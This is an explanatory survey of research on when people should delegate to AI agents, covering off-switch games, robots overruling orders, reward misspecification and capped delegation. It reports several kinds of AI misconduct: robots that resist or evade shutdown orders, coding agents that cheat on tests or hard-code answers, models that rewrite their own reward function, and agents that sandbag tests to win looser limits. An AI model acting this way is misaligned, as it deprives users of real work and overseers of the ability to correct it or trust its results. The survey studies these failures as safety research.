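| 11 | 80% | 0.18 | 63% | 0.08 |
| 51 | 96% | 0.34 | 76% | 0.21 |
| 501 | 100% | 0.38 | 99% | 0.44 |

The more error-prone traveller has more to gain from the robot's autonomy, but she has to wait longer for it because the robot learns less about what she wants from each of her orders.

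Milli and colleagues find the same pattern in their simulations, which have 10 actions with 10 features each. They draw the weights and features from a standard normal distribution and set β to 2 unless they are varying it. The robot's advantage rises towards its maximum while its obedience falls. With noisier humans, the advantage ends up larger but takes longer to get there. Early on, it can be smaller for a noisy human than for a careful one, so someone running a short trial could easily conclude that the people who make the most mistakes benefit least from autonomy.

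The ideal robot takes too much computation in complex environments, so the simulated one uses the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the set of weights that would have made her orders so far most probable. This estimate leaves out any prior expectation about what people want, which makes the robot unusually obedient at the start. Milli and colleagues prove that it follows the first order if any robot that acts on estimated weights would. If nearly all travellers hate layovers, the ideal robot might instead treat a first order for a flight with a layover as a slip.

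### When the robot has the wrong model

These guarantees assume that the robot's model of the human is correct. Milli and colleagues break this assumption in two ways, starting with β.

A robot that uses maximum likelihood takes the same actions even if it has the wrong β. Its estimate depends only on the ratio of the weights to β, so if it believes the human is twice as noisy as she is, it doubles all the weights and the ranking of the actions stays the same. A wrong β can change the ideal robot's actions, because it uses β to decide how far her orders should outweigh its prior expectations. Suppose it starts out 80% sure that a traveller prefers the window, and she orders the aisle three times. With the correct β of 2, it considers the aisle slightly more likely (53%) and obeys. If it wrongly assumes a β of 5, it puts the aisle at 31% and overrules her.

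*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) suggests that a robot learning rewards from a person should err towards underestimating her rationality. It finds that overestimating it makes the robot learn badly, because the robot fits its estimate of the rewards to her mistakes, while underestimating her rationality does much less harm. This advice is about learning, however, and in the aisle example a robot that underestimates the traveller's judgement also overrules her.

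The second error is in the robot's model of what the human cares about. Milli and colleagues give the robot either too few features or extra, irrelevant ones. With extra features, the robot is more obedient than it would be with the correct model, but its advantage stays positive and still converges to the maximum. With missing features, it is less obedient than it should be, and its advantage can become negative, meaning it does worse than a robot that always obeys.

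An example, again with invented numbers, shows how this happens. Each trip has two possible flights. The lower price is worth 1 point to the traveller, and landing near her mother's home, which only one of the flights does, is worth 2. The same flight has both advantages on half the trips, so the better flight is ahead by 3 points on those trips and by 1 point on the rest. One robot has learned both preferences. Another has no feature for her mother, learns from her orders that she usually likes low prices, and always books the cheaper flight.

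| | Knows both features | Knows only price |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience, β = 2 | 72% | 60% |
| Autonomy advantage, β = 2 | +0.46 | −0.04 |
| Obedience, β = 1 | 84% | 61% |
| Autonomy advantage, β = 1 | +0.21 | −0.29 |

At β = 2, the traveller loses 0.46 points per trip through her own mistakes. The price-only robot never makes those mistakes, but it books the wrong flight whenever the more expensive one lands near her mother, and she loses 0.50 points as a result. At β = 1, she makes fewer mistakes while the loss from the robot's bookings stays at 0.50, so letting it overrule her is clearly a bad idea.

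The delegation threshold in this model is therefore the point where the loss from the human's errors equals the loss from errors in the robot's model of her. It resembles the squared-error threshold, except that her mistakes replace her ignorance and the robot's mistaken model replaces a rival goal. More orders can correct a badly estimated weight, but they can't add a missing feature, so the price-only robot just becomes more confident that she likes cheap flights.

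### A test for missing features

Milli and colleagues propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is too simple. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasts ten orders in their experiment. For each order, it also works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first it ever received. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should almost always have obeyed. If the share of orders it would have obeyed is noticeably below 100%, the robot stays obedient permanently. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimate.

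The test works because a model with too few features can't explain some orders. With 10 flights and 10 randomly drawn features, every flight is the best under some set of weights. If the robot's model includes only price, only the cheapest or most expensive flight can be best, so no weight can explain an order for the third-cheapest. In the simulations, the robot with the test had a higher advantage than the one without it when features were missing, and did equally well when none were.

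However, the test can miss flaws in a robot's model. With only two flights to choose from, either can be best on price alone, so the price-only robot above would pass with a perfect score and then start overruling the traveller. Carey (2017) gives a more worrying example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, in which a robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always orders the good one, and the robot predicts her orders perfectly because it can't tell the two actions apart. When the trial period ends, it carries out the bad one every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would pass the test and then never shut down.

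### Errors that follow a pattern

Pooling orders corrects a person's mistakes only if the mistakes vary from one order to the next. The model of a noisily rational human assumes that they do. But if a traveller keeps ordering window seats because the booking page selects them by default, five hundred orders will make the robot more confident of the wrong answer than five would.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares a robot that knows what kind of errors a simulated human makes with one that always assumes random noise. Some kinds of irrationality make a person's preferences harder to infer and others make them easier to infer, but assuming the wrong kind harms the inference far more than any of the irrationalities does. In one example, a short-sighted human in a gridworld looks at most four steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a distant one. The robot that assumes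 random noise treats her as having seen both, so it infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much to her as the distant one, or more.

Small errors in a robot's model of the human can badly mislead it about what she wants. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) constructs a case in which the real human differs from the model only by overrating a tiny range of actions, and only if she has a particular kind of preference. A robot that observes one action from this range infers nearly the opposite of what she wants. The case is deliberately adversarial, so it doesn't establish that ordinary errors have this effect.

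Assuming that a human errs at random is still better than assuming she never errs. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a method that assumes a perfectly rational human tolerates no error in that assumption, while one that assumes a noisily rational human tolerates many kinds. Neither method tolerates a wrong estimate of how heavily she discounts the future. Milli and colleagues' finding that β hardly matters for a maximum-likelihood robot is therefore reassuring only about the amount of noise, not about mistakes that aren't random.

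### When the robot is faulty

Carey's main objection is to the theorem that an ideal robot never does worse than an obedient one. The theorem assumes that the robot has a correct model, but people most need a shutdown order to work when something has gone wrong. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. One time in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the bad outcome at +54 instead of −50. The robot then takes the risky action whatever the human orders, so 5% of all games end in the loss of 50, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points. Since a game can yield at most 2 points, the human is better off without the robot whatever strategy she uses.

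A shutdown order doesn't help if the faulty robot treats it as more evidence about the human's preferences, because the robot will calculate that it should carry on. If the designers instead hard-wire the robot to shut down when told, the human can order the safe action first, then order a shutdown if the robot does something else. This earns 0.9 on average, but it fails if the robot can avoid situations in which the human could give the order. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, separate module that engineers can verify, and that the robot should have no incentive to get around it.

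*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach. *Corrigibility* is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The paper proves that, across a broad class of environments, no single reward can satisfy all five conditions of a well-known definition of corrigibility. It instead ranks separate rewards, so that the safety rewards rule out actions before the task reward is considered. Designers would still have to write the safety rewards correctly, and a sign error there could be as harmful as in Carey's example.

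### Other reasons not to defer

Even a perfectly rational human is not always the right one to decide if she can't see everything the robot sees. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that helps a user delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows which version the deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

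| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the robot instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Running old code does little harm even when it is the wrong choice, and once she knows the robot's policy, she can infer from being asked that the code is new. So the rule that a robot should always obey a rational human holds only if she knows at least as much as it does. Garber and colleagues also show that when the human has more information, the robot's best policy can be to defer *less* often, so the effect of a well-meant improvement is hard to predict.

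Repeating the game causes other problems. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds with two actions, worth −1 and 1. The robot proposes the bad action first, and the human tells it to shut down. A robot that maximises her total payoff stays on, because the other action might be good and 99 rounds remain. Letting her answer "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this, since she can then reject a proposal without ending the game. But if each question takes her time, the best robot stops asking about actions it is fairly sure of. The post considers this departure from strict deference tolerable, because the robots in its examples usually pause or try something else and rarely carry out the rejected action.

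A robot that keeps learning will also have less and less reason to ask. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a robot that learns a person's tastes from her choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter, and allows for some error in those choices. They confirm that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is still uncertain about what she wants. Losing that uncertainty does little harm if the robot has learned her tastes correctly, but if its model lacks a feature she cares about, it will become certain of something false and stop listening when she most needs it to listen.

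### Refusing without taking over

When Milli and colleagues' robot rejects an order, it chooses another action itself. A guide dog that won't step into traffic only refuses, and the handler has to give another command. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this kind of refusal. The human proposes a move and can tell only whether it leads straight to the goal. The assistant can also see which moves are harmful, and it either obeys or blocks the move. It earns a point for blocking a harmful move and loses one for blocking a harmless one.

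They show that if the goal is within reach, the best play for both sides reaches it safely, even though the assistant earns nothing for getting there. Their model also contains "safety traps", groups of states from which no harmless move leads to the goal. An assistant in a trap can earn points forever by blocking harmful proposals, while the human never reaches the goal. The paper reports no experiments, and its results assume that the assistant never misjudges a hazard.

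*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine should give reasons whenever it refuses an order, and that the user should often be able to override the refusal. Users could override a refusal meant to protect themselves, but not one that protects bystanders, who haven't agreed to the risk. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that the machine should first infer the plan behind an order and check whether it conflicts with the person's goals, since an order that looks like a mistake may be part of a sensible plan.

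A price-only robot that decides worse than the traveller can still help her by objecting. Suppose it cannot overrule her but objects whenever she orders the dearer flight. She then chooses again with the same chance of error, and her second choice stands. At β = 2, she loses 0.36 points per trip under this arrangement, compared with 0.46 when she decides alone and 0.50 when the robot decides. At β = 1, however, she loses 0.24 with the objections and 0.21 without them. She now makes fewer expensive mistakes for the robot to catch, so its objections save her only 0.07 points per trip, while she loses 0.10 by abandoning good choices. The calculation assumes that her second choice is independent of her first. If the robot explains that it objects only to the price, she can take her mother into account and ignore the objection.

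## Does a more capable agent deserve more autonomy?

An agent that books flights can outperform a traveller for three reasons. It may have better *information*, such as delay records she has never seen. It may have more *optimisation power*, which is how effectively an agent finds the choice that scores best by its own measure, and so compare ten thousand itineraries where she compares ten. Or it may have wider *reach*, which is the set of decision problems and options open to it, and so be able to buy seats that airlines don't offer to the public. People call all three capability, but each moves the delegation threshold differently. More of any of them can make delegation a worse choice, even though people tend to assume that a more capable agent has earned more freedom.

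### Better information

In the squared-error model, the principal should accept a bias of up to √(V_H − V_A), where V_H and V_A are the variances of her errors and the agent's. Better information lowers V_A and raises this threshold, but never above √V_H, the standard deviation of her own errors. For the conference organiser, whose guesses have a standard deviation of 15 lunches, an agent with random errors half as large as hers has a threshold of 13, and one with no random errors has a threshold of 15. She therefore shouldn't use an agent that always orders 16 lunches too many, however good its information is.

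The formula treats the agent's bias as fixed while its random errors shrink, but in real models both can change. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split language models' errors the same way, into bias squared plus variance. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and checked whether it kept making the same mistake. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. Models also became more erratic the longer they reasoned or acted. A principal can average out erratic errors by running the agent several times, but this doesn't reduce bias. Bias in these measurements is a consistent departure from the right answer, which can come from ignorance as well as from a rival goal, so it can't be used directly as the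 bias term in the delegation formula.

In a yes-or-no decision, more information can make a misaligned agent worse. Xu proves this in a model with two possible states and two actions. The principal and the agent each switch from one action to the other when the probability of one state passes a cutoff, and misalignment is the distance between their cutoffs. If the probability falls between the cutoffs, they want different actions.

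In an invented example, a traveller with a tight connection thinks she has an 80% chance of missing it. She considers rebooking needlessly as bad as missing the connection, so she rebooks whenever the chance of missing it is above 50%. Her agent gives more weight to avoiding change fees and rebooks only above 70%. It also receives a private report on whether she will make the connection.

| Accuracy of the report | Agent's estimate of a missed connection after a reassuring report | What the agent does | How often it is right |
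|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | always rebooks | 80% |
| 60% | 73% | always rebooks | 80% |
| 70% | 63% | follows the report | 70% |
| 80% | 50% | follows the report | 80% |
| 90% | 31% | follows the report | 90% |

On her own, the traveller always rebooks and is right 80% of the time. If the agent's report is less than about 63% accurate, the agent always rebooks too, so delegating makes no difference. At 70% accuracy, a reassuring report lowers the agent's estimate that rebooking is right to 63%. That is below its 70% cutoff, so it keeps the connection, although the traveller would still have rebooked if she had seen the report. Between about 63% and 80% accuracy, the agent therefore makes worse decisions than she does, even though it knows more. Above 80%, a reassuring report would have changed her mind too, and delegating improves decisions. If the agent's cutoff were 60% instead of 70%,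 the harmful range would start at 73%.

The loss arises when both parties lean towards the action the agent likes less and the agent goes from knowing very little to knowing a moderate amount, but only if the principal has to delegate. Xu proves that a principal who is free to decide for herself never loses from a better-informed agent, because she can go back to what she was doing before. An organisation that gives its agent a better data feed has this protection only if somebody reconsiders the delegation afterwards. Xu's agent is a human professional, but the proof applies equally well to software.

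Alice's earnings show the same dip in the box game. With no hint, a Bob with a constant of −1.7 always opens the box and earns her 2. With the partial hint, he refuses too often and earns her 1.83. With full knowledge, he earns her 3.67.

### Harder optimisation

An agent can also improve without learning anything new, by searching harder for whatever it values. A booking agent that aims for low fares will first find real bargains. If it keeps searching, it will find 5 a.m. departures and separate tickets that strand the traveller if one flight is late.

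A simple illustrative model, which is this reference's own, describes the pattern. Let k be the strength of the agent's optimisation, and let the true value to the principal be

k − 0.05k².

The k term represents improvements that both parties want. The 0.05k² term is what she loses because the agent's measure leaves out something she cares about. If she decides alone, she gets 3.2.

| Optimisation strength k | Value to the principal | Compared with her own 3.2 |
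|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | worse |
| 4 | 3.2 | equal |
| 7 | 4.55 | better |
| 10 | 5 | better |
| 16 | 3.2 | equal |
| 20 | 0 | worse |

Delegation is the better choice only when k is between 4 and 16. Someone who upgrades the agent from 4 to 7 and then to 10 will see improvement each time, and could easily conclude that the next upgrade will help too. If the agent's own score is k, it rises with every upgrade, so it doesn't show when upgrades stop helping.

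The model also has a misalignment threshold. If c replaces 0.05, delegation is the better choice when

c < (k − 3.2)/k².

The limit rises from 0.05 at k = 4 to a peak of about 0.078 at k = 6.4, then falls to 0.042 at k = 20 and 0.023 at k = 40. Making the optimiser stronger therefore increases the tolerance for misalignment at first, but beyond the peak, a stronger optimiser must be more closely aligned to be worth using. In the squared-error model, by contrast, better information never reduces the tolerance. The decline at high k comes from the assumption that harm grows with the square of k, so the model shows how optimisation could backfire but is not evidence that it does.

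Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, provided some of the first systematic evidence. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. They rewarded the agents according to a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for what the designers want, and then scored them by the true reward. Depending on the environment, an agent drove some of the cars on a simulated highway, tightened or relaxed social distancing in a simulated pandemic, gave insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, or played the Atari game Riverraid. Some of the nine proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, while others measured the wrong quantity or measured the right one in only part of the environment.

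Pan and colleagues varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. True reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases, and it fell abruptly in four of those five.

| Environment | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | 1 | 1 | 0 |

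In one traffic case, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge onto the highway while slowing the other cars only slightly. Larger ones kept their car stopped on the ramp. This raised average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but it also raised average commute time, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. The illustrative curve above is too gentle to represent this case. A principal who tests a series of slightly weaker agents would see that curve flatten before it falls, but here the behaviour changed without warning as the networks got larger.

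In most cases the proxy had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, so a designer who compared the two would have been reassured that the proxy was sound.

But some of the falls depend on what the researchers counted as the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They scored worse because the true reward included the political cost of acting before the public saw signs of infection. With the simulated diabetic patient, larger networks reduced medical risk but used more insulin, and the true reward measured the patient's expected costs. A patient whose insurer pays for insulin might well prefer the larger network.

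Pan and colleagues tried other ways of making agents more capable. In Riverraid, under a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, more virus testing also lowered the true reward slightly. They group all of these under optimisation power, although more testing gives the agent better information and finer control gives it more options.

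Their experiments compare stronger agents with weaker ones, not with a human who keeps the decision, so they don't give a delegation threshold. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) comes closer. It reuses the traffic, pandemic and glucose environments and compares each agent with a "base policy", which in traffic follows a standard model of human driving. Agents that optimised only the proxy scored below the base policy on true reward, but agents that were also penalised for straying into situations the base policy rarely reaches scored above it. In the illustrative model, the penalty keeps k inside the window. The penalty has to be stronger when the correlation between proxy and true reward is weaker.

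### Do stronger language models do better?

More recent experiments use language models, and their results are mixed. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the observed reward in their text gridworlds. In the gridworld with the part-time supervisor, hidden performance, which measures what the designers wanted, stayed near zero for the two smallest models. It reached about 10 in two of three runs at 7 billion parameters and about 25 at 14 billion. Observed reward was about 25 and 40 at those two sizes, so the gap between the two measures stayed at roughly 15 points. Hidden performance more than doubled, which is a reason to prefer the larger model that the gap alone does not show.

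In another of their environments, Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track but earns reward for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models both learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. They collected about 22 points of observed reward and ended with a hidden performance near zero, out of a possible 50 or so. Doubling the model's size therefore helped a great deal in one environment and not at all in the other. To limit costs, the researchers stopped the 14-billion-parameter runs in both environments before they had fully converged.

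Results on coding are similarly mixed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, and told models to follow the instructions. A model could pass only by cheating. On tasks from real software projects, more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer in the comparison, cheated on 54% of tasks when the tests contradicted each other and on 76% when a single expected answer was wrong. But newer, more capable Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

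*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite relationship with capability. The researchers gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that used those features together. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden ones, although even the strongest fell short. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just stored the answers to the visible tests.

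The two results are probably compatible. The impossible tasks can't be passed honestly, so greater skill can only make an agent's cheating more successful. In Zhao and colleagues' tasks, a good enough agent can build what the user asked for. A principal deciding whether to give a stronger agent more freedom therefore has to ask whether its tasks can be done honestly, which she may not know in advance.

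Zhao and colleagues also separate the strength of the model from the amount of optimisation. Letting an agent revise its code for more rounds did not reliably close the gap between its scores on visible and hidden tests, and in several setups the worst cases got worse. The gap also grew with the size of the task, reaching at most 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 for those over 25,000. They call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it is likely to be honest failure, since connecting the parts of a large program is difficult. The program doesn't work in either case, but the user would respond to the two problems differently.

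*EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark of cheating by coding agents, finds no significant trend in the cheating rate over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as capability rose, though the results don't rule out that cheating has moved to harder tasks. Few of these studies vary one kind of capability while holding the others fixed, and none compares the agent with a principal who does the work herself.

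*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of reward hacking and rates their evidence as consistent but weak. In one, Denison and colleagues trained language models in a series of environments that were progressively easier to exploit. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in new environments. They did so in less than 1% of cases, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour. An agent can only do this if it has access to the code that computes its reward.

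### Wider reach

Herrmann and colleagues isolate the effect of reach with another set of boxes. Alice and Bob now have the same values and beliefs, and each opens a box if its contents are worth at least zero on average. Alice can encounter three boxes and Bob can encounter five. Every box within a person's reach is equally likely to come up, and refusing a box yields zero.

| Box | Possible contents | Average | Decision | Who can encounter it |
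|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | open | both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | open | both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | refuse | both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | open | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | open | Bob |

By this reference's own calculation, Alice expects (2 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.67 per box, on her own and (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.9 if she delegates to Bob. Herrmann and colleagues' net score, where lower is better, is −0.11 for Alice and −1.57 for Bob, so it also favours delegating. Bob makes the same choice as Alice on every box they share, so a test on only those boxes would show no difference between them and give no reason to delegate.

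Bob improves Alice's payoff by 1.23 per box, so she would gain even if he charged a fee of 1 for each one. Herrmann and colleagues point out that wide reach can compensate for much worse misalignment than this. Even an agent that tries to minimise her payoff is worth using if its worst option is better for her than her own best option.

The conclusion reverses when the options are worse, for example when boxes 4 and 5 are replaced with two boxes that each hold −6, −2 or 2, for an average of −2. The next table (also my own arithmetic) gives Alice's expected payoff from an aligned Bob and from an overeager one who values opening any box at 3 points more than she does.

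| Boxes Bob can encounter | Aligned Bob | Bob too eager by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's three only | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Alice's three and the two good ones | 1.90 | 1.57 |
| Alice's three and the two bad ones | 0.40 | −0.73 |

The eager Bob is worth using with the good boxes, although he would be a poor choice if he had only Alice's boxes. With the bad boxes he loses her money, and even the aligned Bob does worse than her own 0.67, because he has to refuse three of his five boxes while she refuses only one of her three. For an aligned agent, wider reach favours delegation only if the extra problems are worth more on average than the ones the principal would have faced.

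In this example, nobody chooses which box comes up. If Bob could choose and shared Alice's values, more boxes would never hurt her, because he could ignore the bad ones. A misaligned Bob would pick whichever box scored best by his own measure, so each extra box would give him another chance to find one he likes and she doesn't. The finer control over acceleration in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation may have done harm this way.

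The size of an agent's advantage is also a poor guide to how much misalignment it can have before it stops being worth using. Suppose one Bob has the five original boxes, and another has only Alice's three but can see exactly what each of them holds. If both are aligned, the well-informed Bob is more capable, since he earns Alice 3.22 per box and the five-box Bob earns her 1.90. But if the well-informed Bob's constant rises above 10, he opens everything and earns her 0.11, less than she would get alone. The five-box Bob still earns her at least 1.57, however eager he is. The well-informed Bob can be more reluctant, though, and is worth using down to a constant of −12, while the five-box Bob is worth using only down to −5. A principal therefore can't set a delegation threshold from a capability gap without also knowing what kind of capability it is.

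## Must autonomy be all or nothing?

A traveller who uses a booking agent can give it limited autonomy. She can let it spend up to £400, let it handle only domestic trips, or approve each booking before it goes through. Limits like these can make an agent worth using even if she shouldn't give it full autonomy.

### What a blanket grant requires

Suppose first that the agent shares the principal's values, so it can go wrong only by having worse beliefs. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, ask when a person should defer to an expert's opinions. Their answer is that she defers if she would rather use the expert's opinions than her own for any decision she might face, as if she were giving the expert power of attorney. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call *total trust*. The principal totally trusts the agent if

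E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t, where E is her own expectation. If she learns that the agent expects a delay of at least two hours, for instance, she must then expect at least two hours herself. The same has to hold for every other quantity, including the profit on any possible bet.

Total trust, unlike an older principle called Reflection, doesn't require Alice to adopt the agent's exact opinions. Reflection fails if the expert may be unsure of its own expertise. In the earlier example with two states, hearing that the agent is 80% sure of the first state makes Alice certain of it. She would be wrong to settle on 80% herself, but she should still let the agent decide.

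When values can differ too, the requirement becomes much stricter. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal accepts the agent's choice in every possible decision only if learning exactly what it believes and values would lead her to rank all the options the way it does. She needn't agree with it beforehand, since it may know things she doesn't.

The proof turns any remaining disagreement into a decision Alice would rather make herself. Suppose that, after learning the agent's beliefs and values, she would prefer option a while the agent would pick option b. The proof then constructs two new options. If the agent has exactly those beliefs and values, the first gives the result of a and the second gives the result of b. Otherwise both give the same result. The agent knows its own beliefs and values, so it picks the second. Alice prefers the first even before she learns anything about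 the agent, because the two differ only in the case where she would prefer a. She therefore shouldn't delegate this decision.

The argument depends on an assumption that the paper calls *richness*. Whenever two options are possible, so is any option that gives the result of one if some event happens and the result of the other if it doesn't. (Another assumption deals with ties, where an indifferent agent might pick either option.)

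The paper's rain bets show how much less agreement is needed when the range of decisions is narrower. Alice can leave all of these bets to the underconfident agent, even though it refuses some tickets that she would buy if she knew its forecast. When this agent forecasts a 60% chance of rain, it always rains, and when it forecasts 40%, it never does.

This reference adds one more ticket to the example. It costs 0.9 and pays 1 if it rains, but it is void unless the agent puts rain at 60%. Alice would buy it, because it is valid half the time and always wins when it is valid, so it earns her 0.05 on average. The agent thinks the ticket is worth only 0.6 and refuses it. Adding this one ticket is therefore enough to make full delegation of the rain bets a mistake.

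Hardly anybody sells such tickets, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the theorem in practice. Under the theorem, an agent doesn't qualify for blanket autonomy if there is even one decision, however contrived, that the principal would do better to make herself. A principal who only wants good results on average, over decisions that are likely to come up, can accept far more misalignment. But some options that depend on the agent's own opinion are ordinary, such as a standing order to book the larger hall if the agent forecasts more than 200 guests.

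A principal can also trust an agent about one subject and not about others. *local trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a weather forecaster who always announces a 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% chance of rain. Before hearing her forecast, her client puts the chance at 40%. When she says 75%, he thinks the chance is only 70%, but he expects rain on 75% of the days when she says 75% or more. If he has to decide in advance whether he or she will make all his bets on rain, he should choose her.

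He could do better still by hearing the forecast before choosing. Suppose a ticket costs 0.72 and rain is certain whenever the forecaster says 100%. Without her forecast, he never buys. If she decides for him, she buys whenever she says 75% or more, which earns him 0.03 per ticket. If he heard her forecast first, he would buy only at 100% and earn an average of about 0.047 for each day on which she says 75% or more (this reference's own arithmetic). An agent can therefore deserve full authority over a subject when the principal would otherwise choose without its forecast, but still do worse than a principal who has heard it.

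*A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) restates a result of Dorst and colleagues in a way that makes this kind of limited trust easier to check. The principal totally trusts the agent about a quantity exactly when she expects its estimate to be at least as accurate as her own on every measure of accuracy from a standard class. A good forecasting record can support that expectation for rain, but no record covers every question, and a record of accurate forecasts can't show that the agent shares her goals.

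### A cap on the action

A principal who knows that an agent tends to go too far can cap how far it goes. Bergemann and colleagues work out the best cap for such *capped delegation* in the squared-loss model, where the state is between 0 and 1 and the agent is fully informed. The agent picks the state plus its bias b if the cap allows it, and otherwise picks the cap.

The best cap is 1 − b. With this cap, the agent takes the same action, 1 − b, in every state above 1 − 2b, and that action is the midpoint of those states. Any other cap would be off-centre for the states in which it binds.

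The expected loss follows from the same split. In a share 1 − 2b of cases the agent is free, which costs the principal b². In the remaining share, 2b, she gets one fixed action for a range of states 2b wide, which costs (2b)²/12, or b²/3. Her expected loss is therefore

(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − 4b³/3.

| Agent's bias | She decides alone | Agent without a cap | Agent with the best cap | Cases in which the cap binds |
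|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 | 50% |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 60% |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 80% |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 100% |

The cap raises the delegation threshold from 0.289 to 0.5. At a bias of 0.5, the cap is also 0.5 and the agent always reaches it, so the agent does what the principal would have done without an agent. At a bias of 0.3, an uncapped agent is worse than no agent and its advice would be worthless, but a capped agent still removes over a third of the principal's loss. When the bias is small, the cap makes little difference.

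If anywhere from 0 to 100 people may come to the conference each day and the agent orders 25 lunches too many, the organiser should cap its orders at 75. Up to 25 people will then go without lunch on the busiest days. She accepts this because without the cap the agent would order too many every day, including the many days when 75 lunches are plenty.

A cap corrects an agent's bias only if the agent tends to choose values that are too high. The traveller's agent puts too much weight on low fares, so a spending limit of £400 would not correct its bias. She would need a rule against long layovers or a minimum fare, which is the equivalent of the organiser's cap. But an unnecessary cap does little harm. A cap of 0.75 reduces the principal's loss by 0.021 if the bias is 0.25 and increases it by only 0.005 if the bias is zero.

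The principal can also set a useful cap without knowing the bias exactly. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the best one is then

1 − √(average squared bias),

provided that no possible bias is larger than this cap. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. The average squared bias is 0.085, so an uncapped agent is slightly worse than the principal on her own. The best cap is about 0.71, and it lowers her expected loss to 0.047. Under the same condition, they show that she can't improve on this single cap by offering the agent a choice of permissions and hoping that it reveals its bias by what it picks.

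Bergemann and colleagues also consider an agent that can't take every action. In their model, capability is a ceiling c on the action, so it means reach and has nothing to do with what the agent knows. The best cap for an agent with a known ceiling is whichever is lower, c or 1 − b. For an agent with a bias of 0.25, this reference's own calculation gives these expected losses if the principal imposes no cap:

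| Highest action the agent can take | Her expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.048 |
| 0.75 | 0.042 |
| 1.00 | 0.052 |
| No ceiling | 0.063 |

An upgrade that raises the ceiling from 0.6 to 0.75 helps her. Any further upgrade makes the agent worse for her unless she adds a cap of 0.75, in which case the upgrade has no effect. A weak agent may therefore work well without restrictions only because its own limits act as a cap.

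If the principal doesn't know the agent's ceiling, she could test the agent and set the cap by the result. An agent can hide ability on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*, but it can't fake ability it lacks. Whether the test helps depends on how bias changes with capability. In one of the paper's illustrations, bias is 0.4c − 0.1, so more capable agents are more biased. The principal would like to cap an agent with a ceiling of 0.8 at 0.78, and one with a ceiling of 1 at 0.70. The stronger agent then does better by posing as the weaker one, which gets the higher cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that in such cases the test doesn't help her, and she might as well give every agent the same cap.

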